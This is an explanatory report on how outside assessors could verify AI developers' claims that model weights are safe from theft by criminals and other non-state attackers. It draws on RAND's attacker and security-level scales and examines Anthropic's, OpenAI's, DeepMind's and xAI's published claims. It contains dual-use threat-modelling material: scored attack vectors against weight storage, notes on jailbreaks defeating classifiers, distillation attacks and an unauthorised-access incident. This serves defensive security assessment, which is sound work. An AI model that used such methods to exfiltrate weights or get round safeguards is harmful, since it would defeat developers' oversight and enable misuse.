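# Independent verification of AI developers' security claims against non-state attackers

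## Model weights, possible thieves and the meaning of verification

The most capable AI models are stored as very large files, which the companies that train them have to protect from theft. Since 2025, some of these companies have publicly claimed that criminals, amateurs and other attackers without government backing would probably fail to steal a model. Independent verification means that someone outside the company checks whether such a claim is true. Before testing starts, the assessor has to know what a thief would gain, which thieves the claim covers and what would count as verifying it.

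### What a thief gains

An AI model begins as an architecture, a design for an enormous calculation with adjustable numbers. During training, computers run huge amounts of data through the calculation and adjust the numbers to improve the model's answers. The adjusted numbers are the model's weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who helped write *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, told the trade publication SecurityWeek that "weights" is a casual term for everything a model learns in training. Later writers on the subject have adopted the report's categories of attacker and levels of defence.

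In that report, RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, take up terabytes of storage. The weights are worth stealing because they spare a thief the cost of training, which reportedly came to $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, as well as the need for training data and research expertise. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated that running a 2024 model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture offers the developer little protection because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know, one of them could memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

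Someone who steals a model's weights can also run it without the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their requests to computers the developer controls. The developer can screen and log those requests and close accounts. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, points out that whoever holds the weights controls the model instead and can easily disable the safeguards. Misuse through the API and theft of the weights are therefore separate problems, and good API filters are no evidence that the weights are safe from theft.

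A developer cannot get stolen weights back. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and anyone with a copy can make more on machines the owner will never find. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It relied on press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

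This permanence creates a difficulty for any security claim that covers only criminals. Stein-Perlman observes that extremists who cannot steal a model themselves may still obtain it, because a more sophisticated thief, such as a state, could take the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly. He adds that the companies avoid discussing this possibility. A developer's claim about its defences against criminal gangs could be true, and a gang could still have its model a year later. Verifying the narrower claim is still worthwhile because it addresses theft by the criminals themselves.

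Defenders have some advantages, since terabytes of weights are slow to move and fairly easy to notice on the way out, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. RAND focused on weights partly for this reason, judging them easier to secure than architecture or training data. But RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. An assessment limited to the public API would therefore leave the other four unexamined.

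### Why developers began to make the claims in 2025

A developer can argue that a model is safe either because it lacks dangerous abilities or because safeguards keep people from abusing the abilities it may have. According to Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, the companies relied on the first argument until about May 2025. Within a few months four of them had moved to the second, because they accepted that their best models might help people build biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, also in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that the model required safeguards.

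When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it introduced the stricter protections but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities, Anthropic committed to treating a model as past a danger threshold whenever it could not show, as required, that the model was below it.

The threshold also explains why the claims concern thieves without a state behind them. As Anthropic framed it, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The worry is that many more people could do this sort of damage, and a government with its own weapons laboratories would not add to that number. Stein-Perlman's impression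 is that OpenAI draws a similar line, with a "High" threshold for help to novices and a separate "Critical" one for help to experts.

Suppose a model could help a novice build a weapon. The novice could use it through the API or get a copy of the weights. On the API, the developer relies mainly on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Against theft it relies on security, because a thief can run the model without the classifiers. The decision to release a model therefore came to depend partly on the claim that criminals could not steal it. Only a year earlier, when RAND published its report, Nevo could still say that AI security had until recently been mainly a commercial concern. A company that exaggerates how well it protects its trade secrets mostly harms itself and its investors, but exaggerating the security of a dangerous model puts other people at risk, and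 they have no way to check the claim.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of defence

"Non-state attacker" covers anyone from a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool to a criminal firm with paid staff. RAND's scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, classifies attacks by the people, time and money behind them. A second RAND scale, SL1 to SL5, describes levels of security, and each level is meant to stop attackers in the OC category of the same number. RAND developed both scales in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints both sets of definitions.

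| Attacker category | Comparable effort | RAND's examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers whose attacks are completely untargeted | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack infrastructure | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups in untargeted or low-priority attacks | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
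| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Many world-renowned criminal hacker groups; well-resourced terrorist organisations; disgruntled employees; industrial espionage organisations | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Many leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
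| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

The scale ranks operations, and each budget covers a single one, so the same attackers can appear at two levels. A capable criminal group that sweeps the internet for easy victims belongs in OC2, but it may belong in OC3 once it has picked a target and committed several months to it. How much a group would spend if it wanted a particular model's weights matters more than its usual level of effort, which may be a poor guide.

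Non-state attackers fall almost entirely into OC1 to OC3. RAND places "many" world-renowned criminal groups in OC3, rather than all of them, so a few may exceed it. The OC4 budget is only ten times larger, at $10 million instead of $1 million, and a very successful gang might afford that. Such a gang would normally lack the other OC4 attributes, including legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Still, a claim to stop all non-state attackers is slightly stronger than a claim to defend against OC3, and an assessor should ask the developer which it means.

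OC3 covers both outside gangs and insiders. A gang has skill, money and attack infrastructure but starts with no access, while an insider, who might be a senior member of the research team, already has access and needs much less of everything else. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A claim pitched at SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND left out of the threats that level addresses but called, in the same passage, one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 is the first level that covers the full range of non-state thieves. Stein-Perlman considered it the appropriate level for the models of August 2025, but held that real assurance of safety would take SL5.

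None of the levels guarantees security, and the goals are worded more weakly at the higher levels. Each level consists of a goal (to thwart a certain class of attack) and a benchmark, which lists the measures that RAND's experts thought a system would need at a minimum to reach the goal. A developer could adopt every measure and still miss the goal, or reach it by other means. RAND offered the benchmarks as guidance and stated that they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some wanted slightly more in SL3 and others slightly less, and they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Claims about security against criminals and amateurs therefore rest on more expert agreement than claims about security against states, but "we meet SL3" still has no single agreed meaning.

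Three scales in this field have similar abbreviations, but their levels are not interchangeable. SL is RAND's scale of defences. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now write WSL, for weight security level, to distinguish it from a new scale for research secrets.) ASL, for AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's scale and covers safeguards against misuse as well as security. Its ASL-3 Security Standard addresses non-state attackers, but the match with SL3 does not continue at higher levels. Stein-Perlman likens the ASL-4 security standard, which addresses states, to SL5. AAL, for AI Assurance Level, is a scale that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed for grading how much confidence an audit deserves. A high AAL does not imply strong security, since an audit at that level could show with great confidence that a company's security is weak.

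### Verification, evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues define "verification" as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An "assessment", in their terms, involves either or both. They define a frontier AI audit as a third-party assessment that verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

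The distinction between verification and evaluation matters because a company can pass one and fail the other. Google DeepMind claimed to have put in place security at SL2, which its own framework recommended. Stein-Perlman found the claim entirely credible but the level inadequate, given what the company's models might enable. Verification alone would have confirmed the claim and missed this problem, because finding it required a judgement about how much security the risk called for. Conversely, a company with respectable defences can fail verification by overstating them.

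Verification also needs a claim precise enough to be tested. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic listed limits on the bandwidth of outgoing data, control over the software on staff computers, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. An assessor can check each of these by looking at settings and logs and by trying to get round them. Anthropic's policy also set the test of being "highly protected against non-state attackers", which is a judgement about attacks that have mostly not happened. Assessors cannot check this directly in a log. They have to infer it from many smaller findings, and two competent assessors may reach different conclusions.

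The results reach readers outside the company in forms that deserve very different weight. The most common is the developer's own statement. Anthropic's report is one, and under its May 2025 policy Anthropic itself decided whether it had met its security standard. Such statements are useful because nobody knows the systems better than the people who run them, and a detailed statement gives later assessors claims to test. But the company has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which commercial deadlines put pressure on the staff who must judge whether precautions are sufficient.

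A developer may also pay an outside firm to test its defences in private. The testers can find serious weaknesses, and privacy lets the company repair them before anyone else learns of them. The value to the public is limited, however. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms rarely become public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The testers may have examined only the office network, and not the servers that hold the weights. A company's statement that external experts tested its security is therefore still the company's own claim, even if it is accurate.

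A published independent finding is more credible because the assessor is accountable for it. The assessor reports what was in scope, what access the team had and what it concluded. The developer may correct factual errors but does not control the conclusion. The published version need not reveal the defences in detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator receive the full report.

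An independent assessment is also weaker when the assessor lacks access. Stein-Perlman owed the companies nothing and published what he thought, but he had to work from what they had disclosed, and by his account OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantive about its security. He rated OpenAI's security slightly above SL2 and called the rating a guess.

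## What the developers claim

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman compared the companies' positions on theft. Anthropic called its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", OpenAI considered the risks "sufficiently minimized", Google DeepMind claimed SL2, and xAI claimed to be secure against "a motivated non-state actor". These claims cover different attackers, and OpenAI's phrase doesn't specify any.

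### The positions of August 2025

DeepMind promises the least, and its claim is the easiest to test. RAND has published a list of measures for SL2, so an assessor knows what to look for. But SL2 is meant to stop attackers only up to OC2, so DeepMind could meet its claim and still have a model stolen by a criminal group that spent months on the attack, or by a disgruntled employee.

xAI's promise is far wider. Read literally, "a motivated non-state actor" takes in the richest criminal syndicate and xAI's own engineers, because nothing in the phrase limits the attacker's money, skill or starting access. To make that good, xAI would need slightly more than SL3, since a few criminal groups may exceed OC3.

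OpenAI's phrase is about risk, which depends on both how likely a theft is and how much harm the thief could then do. A company could think theft was fairly easy and still call the risk sufficiently minimised if it thought a thief could do little harm. The company also decides what counts as sufficient. An assessor would first have to ask OpenAI which attackers it had in mind and how much risk it had accepted.

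Meta was not among the four companies that had begun to rely on safeguards by that summer. It had released the weights of its Llama models for download, so a claim about preventing theft would matter only for the models it keeps private.

The wording for OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI dates from August 2025, and developers revise such wording often. Anthropic alone issued six new versions of its policy between May 2025 and July 2026. An assessor should ask the developer for the text in force on the day testing starts and name that version in the findings. Anthropic's claim deserves the closest reading because the company has published the most detail about it and kept a public record of the changes.

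### Anthropic's claim, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the ASL-3 Security Standard as it stood when the company first applied it. The standard's central test is the phrase "highly protected," followed by two lists of attackers.

The standard covers hacktivists (people who break into systems for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with roughly ten non-state actors that have a state's support or comparable resources and can develop new kinds of attack.

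"Highly protected" has no numerical threshold, so two assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same findings if one required 80 per cent of serious attacks to fail and the other required 99 per cent.

"Most attackers' attempts" could mean most attackers or most attempts. Suppose a developer faces 1,000 attempts in a year, 990 by amateurs and 10 by organised groups. A defence that stops every amateur but none of the groups defeats 99 per cent of attempts. That would meet the standard if the phrase means most attempts, but this reading is hard to defend because the standard lists organised cybercrime separately. An assessor can avoid the problem by reporting a separate result for each kind of attacker.

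The exclusion of about ten non-state actors is harder to interpret. Anthropic does not name them. Groups with state backing are not non-state attackers in the ordinary sense, so excluding them does not narrow a claim about non-state attackers. The rest of the exclusion covers private organisations with the resources of a state. Large technology companies have the money and researchers to mount attacks at that level, and ten seems low if they are included.

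An actor in the excluded group must also be able to build new attack chains that use zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. More groups may be acquiring that ability. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on an AI workflow that yielded more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in one month. If thirty private groups could work this way next year, it is unclear from the standard whether the exclusion would cover all thirty or Anthropic would have to defend against twenty of them.

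A footnote considerably narrows what Anthropic means by "internal employees." The company commits to robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has standing access, or who can request temporary access, is a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. This distinction depends only on access, so an engineer with no hacking skill counts as sophisticated if the company allows her to request access. Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders is also disputed.

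Anthropic said it left out the targeted state programmes and the ten private actors because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do. That part of the claim rests on a finding about the model's abilities, so an assessor verifying the whole claim has to see those tests as well as the defences.

### How the text changed between 2023 and 2026

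The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed specific safeguards for ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 replaced that list with an overall standard that the company had to show it met, and clarified which attackers were in scope.

Anthropic also published a non-binding plan for its defences in October 2024. The plan is preserved in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's web page on the policy's history. The company planned to grant access to weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It also planned to have outside red teams simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders.

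Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the month it launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under a government's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government was involved. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote, but it was a substantial change to the claim about non-state attackers, because they include an engineer who steals a model for her own purposes and starts with close access to the weights.

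Anthropic defended the change by saying it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. The argument works for an employee who wants a private copy, but it is weak for one who publishes the weights, because a single published copy would let anyone download the model and use it without safeguards.

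Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a complete rewrite that separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Under version 3.4, it plans to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The matching recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

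Anthropic mentions precautions against "opportunistic theft" as a likely requirement of the recommendation. RAND uses "opportunistic" for attackers at OC2, one level below gangs that spend months on a single target. Anthropic may not have intended a reference to RAND's term, but an assessor should ask whether the company still means to stop such gangs.

The kind of promise has changed too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected. It now commits to keeping its measures at least as rigorous as they currently are, and being highly protected is a goal it hopes and expects those measures to meet. In a passage of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) dated 22 February 2026 and still on the page in October, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is a reasonable admission, since no defender could honestly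 give that assurance. It also means that the claim describes the defences at a particular time, and a test can confirm it only for that time.

Anthropic's plan differs more from its recommendation for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly at RAND's SL4 for such a model. It plans protections of its own that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more of the ways someone might misuse the model.

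In the rewrite, Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards by ASL level because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, but it still describes its present protections as ASL-2 or ASL-3. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it called the terms descriptively useful and repeated the "highly protected" goal together with the exclusions. The next edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, also uses the label. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an appendix lists cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers that the ASL-3 protections are meant to guard against. Terrorist organisations, which the 2025 standard named, are missing from that list and from the corresponding list in February. The February list gives only examples, so the omission does not necessarily exclude them, but an assessor should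 get this confirmed because terrorists are the thieves who worry people most in connection with biological weapons.

Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest attackers has also changed. In 2025, the reason was that a stolen model would add little to what these attackers could already do. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that no other frontier developer meets that bar either. Unlike the 2025 reason, the later one does not imply that theft by these attackers is nothing to worry about.

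According to the same commentary, Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, models gain abilities faster than defences mature, and other ways of extracting a model's abilities are closing, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. A claim that was true in February could therefore become false even if no control fails.

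### Evidence, secrecy and outside review

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 controls, and it described four of them at some length. It sorted the possible attacks into six vectors:

- compromise of employees' devices
- attacks through suppliers
- physical attacks, including coercion of staff
- compromise of cloud systems
- escalation from limited to wider access
- exfiltration itself

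Security and related work occupied 5.2 per cent of the staff, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent range expected under the standard.

Some of the most useful passages describe unfinished work. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected to tighten them "over time" until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways round them. By February 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls, including a rule that only approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and the rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These are sensible defences against criminals, but listing them does not show how often they fail.

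Outsiders have examined the defences, but mostly in private. Anthropic reported that third-party audits of its early ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improvement, but it did not publish the audits. It also holds general information-security certifications such as ISO 27001, which were not designed to assess whether a criminal group could reach the model weights.

The current policy allows for public review but usually does not require it. Anthropic must obtain one only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that approves the choice of reviewers, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and said that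 he would do so next time if he were in its position. A separate outside review, held about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether the defences work.

Anthropic withholds detail mainly to avoid helping attackers. It says it redacted the public roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid revealing too much about its current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the trust receive the complete version. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them, without indicating which six.

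Developers have good reason to withhold the caveats, because a list of the places where a control does not apply would show an attacker where to start. They have much less reason to withhold basic facts about testing. A developer could repair the faults and then publish who the testers were, when they tested, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights. Readers would learn a good deal from these facts, which would be of little use to an attacker.

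In August 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' security claims were unsupported or doubtful. The criticism that they lack support is stronger, because any reader can look for published test results. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a claim is false.

| Company and date of wording | Attacker named | Strength of the promise | Exclusions | Evidence published | Outside view published |
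|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Most attackers", with criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as examples | Hopes and expects to be "highly protected"; no assurance about future attackers | States that target it; about ten non-state actors; insiders with access to systems that process weights | Ten named controls, with caveats on six withheld | No external review of the August 2026 report requested by the trust |
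| OpenAI, August 2025 | None in the phrase | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | None in the phrase | Nothing substantive, according to Stein-Perlman | Stein-Perlman: slightly above SL2, as a guess |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025 | OC2, by way of RAND's scale | SL2, which can likely thwart most OC2 attacks | Targeted criminal groups, insiders and states, by implication | A public yardstick in RAND's list of SL2 measures | Stein-Perlman: credible, but too low a level |
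| xAI, August 2025 | "A motivated non-state actor" | Secure, without qualification | States, by implication | Not enough to satisfy Stein-Perlman | Stein-Perlman: unsupported or doubtful |
| Meta, August 2025 | None | Not among the companies relying on such a claim | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Making a claim testable

An assessor can test a claim about theft once it specifies five things: the asset, the attacker, the attacker's starting access, the period and the probability of theft that the developer will tolerate. Anthropic's formula supplies the asset and a partial description of the attacker. With the gaps filled, one version would read:

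> During 2027, a criminal group of ten experienced professionals, with $1 million to spend and no existing access to Anthropic's systems, has at most a 5 per cent chance of copying a usable set of Claude Opus 4.6's weights from any system that holds them.

The group's size and budget come from RAND's description of OC3. The date and the 5 per cent are examples, not figures Anthropic has offered.

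"Usable" matters because engineers can compress weights into a smaller file that still works reasonably well, and a thief might settle for that. "Any system that holds them" includes partners' machines, where Anthropic requires equivalent controls. The claim has to state the attacker's starting access because a group that begins with no access faces a much harder task than one that has already bought an employee's password. A developer that wants to cover both kinds of group should make two claims, each with its own probability, and would need a third to cover an ordinary employee.

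The developer also needs to specify whether the probability applies to one group or to all groups combined. In the example, 5 per cent applies to one group. If ten such groups tried during the year, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. To keep the combined risk at 5 per cent, the developer would have to limit each group's chance of success to about 0.5 per cent. The public cares about the combined figure, since one successful theft is enough, but a test usually imitates a single group. To calculate the combined figure from such a test, somebody has to estimate how many groups will try.

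The period a security claim covers also matters. A risk of 5 per cent a year grows to about 14 per cent over three years, and a model may stay dangerous after its developer stops selling it.

A precise claim is riskier for the developer because it can turn out to be false. The assessor and the developer should agree on the wording before the tests begin. Otherwise, if testers break in through a contractor's account, the developer can reply that it never meant to cover contractors, and if the claim only mentions "most attackers", nobody could prove otherwise.

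### What the claims leave out

A developer can lose much of a model's value without losing its weights, for example if algorithmic insights leak. These are the research discoveries that make models better or cheaper to train. A separate RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers them and has its own scale of security levels. Insights need different defences from weights, because a limit on outgoing data can catch terabytes of weights but can't stop an engineer from leaving with an insight she remembers. Anthropic says its wider security programme protects such secrets, but the ASL-3 Security Standard concentrates on weights.

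The omission of training methods matters less when the attackers are criminals or terrorists than when they are a rival company or a state, since most criminals and terrorists who stole a method would still need the computers, data and staff to use it. Even so, an assessor who has verified a claim about weights should not describe the developer's research as secure.

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking into anything, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 removed the ASL-2 standard's commitment to protect against distillation because models at that level had not reached dangerous capabilities.

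Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) accuses seven laboratories based in China of distillation attacks since February, according to CyberScoop. CyberScoop names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu among the seven.

In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to get a real improvement on tests in high-risk areas. It tries to prevent this by showing customers summaries instead of the model's full reasoning. When it trained other models on the protected transcripts, they gained clearly less in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. The biology results leave an important gap, because help with biological weapons was the main reason for making the theft claims.

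People can also use a model without permission and without taking its weights. The same commentary describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had accessed the weights.

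## Why criminals are easier to stop than states

Anthropic's claim covers criminal groups but not states that target the company. An assessor testing such a claim needs to know how much criminals and states differ. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* compares them one attack method at a time.

### How RAND scored the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

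"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Most have been used in documented attacks on real systems. The list also includes some AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented considered likely, and a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

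The experts then estimated how likely a single operation in each attacker category was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. RAND circulated draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. The final scores are rough summaries of opinion, because some experts gave only ranges or comments and most experts commented on a minority of the vectors.

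RAND estimated that criminal syndicates have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning stack (the software that trains and runs it), the same as standard state operations. RAND used this attack as an example when it announced the results, saying that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success and the most capable state more than 80 per cent.

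The full set of scores follows a similar pattern. Amateurs have no attack vector with at least a 60 per cent chance of success. Opportunistic professionals (OC2) have two, criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) have 13, standard state operations (OC4) have 18 and top-priority state operations (OC5) have 29. By this count, an ordinary state operation is only moderately more dangerous than a capable criminal one, and the increase is larger when a leading state makes the theft a top priority.

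These scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only SL1 defences, and an attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights. They are therefore not the odds of stealing a model from a leading developer. A complete theft usually takes several steps. If a gang needed three steps in a row and had a 70 per cent chance at each, its overall chance would be about 34 per cent, or higher if it could try another route after a failure.

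RAND also scored each category of attacker by whichever member was best at each attack vector. In OC3, that might be a gang for one vector and a disgruntled employee for another, so a single group isn't necessarily good at all 13 vectors.

The scores for states may be too low. Most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores for criminals date from 2024, and some may now be higher because of AI tools.

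### What states can do that criminals usually cannot

RAND counted eight attack vectors that were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table has nine such rows, or eight without military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoors in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access | 1 | 2 | 2 |
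| Model extraction (reconstructing the weights from the model's outputs) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks, such as reading the signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking the physical security of hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Placing an agent among the company's recruits | 1 | 3 | 5 |
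| Using leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |

"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score of 1, which allows a chance of up to 20 per cent. An assessor testing a claim about criminals can reasonably spend less time on these vectors, but a quick check of the doors and locks still makes sense.

The table leaves out zero-days, the unknown software flaws that people often associate with states. RAND gave OC3 a 4 for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, only one point below OC4 and OC5. The gap is wider for access to zero-days at scale, where OC3 scores 2, OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5. Criminals usually lack a stockpile, so a gang with one zero-day has no replacement if the developer fixes that flaw, while a state with a stockpile can switch to another.

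A stockpile also makes each attack cheaper. RAND uses $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost to buy or develop a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A gang that paid this for one operation would spend half of the $1 million OC3 budget. A state that already has such a flaw can use it again at little extra cost, although each use risks exposing it. A developer that relies on theft costing more than the model is worth may therefore be wrong about states even if it is right about criminals.

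Criminals can also make money from very old flaws. The creators of the SamSam ransomware had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018 from attacks on systems that still had flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. A company can stop such attacks by installing updates promptly, but no update exists for a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

Physical operations separate the attackers more clearly. A state can draw on years of preparation, trained officers and access to communication networks, and RAND scored eavesdropping and wiretaps at 2 for OC3 but 5 for OC5. Criminals can also use simple physical tricks. RAND gave OC3, OC4 and OC5 the same score of 4 for planting portable devices, and noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

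Criminals and states differ much less in their ability to carry out supply-chain attacks, in which the thief goes through a supplier's product or software. OC3 scores 4 for attacking the services, equipment and outside code that a company uses, and both state categories score 5. An assessor who left suppliers out of a test because attacking them seemed like something spies would do would miss a serious criminal risk.

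States can also spend longer on an operation. An OC3 operation lasts several months, but an OC5 operation can take years, long enough for an agent to get a job at the company and work up to a position with access. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run less ambitious, standard operations (OC4) more than 100 times a year.

Criminals can bribe or extort employees, and RAND gave them a 4 for each, the same as OC4. But a state's officers also have legal cover, so they have less to fear from the police, and the state may have direct power over companies on its own territory. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret, but warned that developers would find their weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power in domestic operations.

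### What the defences cost

RAND's benchmarks become more expensive and more disruptive at each level, and every level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Main additions | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for sensitive actions, frequent updates, outside security reviews | Mostly standard good practice, much of which many organisations already follow |
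| SL3 | Far fewer people with access to the weights, interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, an elite outside red team, two independent layers of security | Less convenient access for researchers and a larger security team |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, processors that protect the weights while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers | Significantly greater losses of productivity and convenience, and possibly changes to how data centres work |
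| SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers | Not achievable in 2024, and likely to require help from national security agencies |

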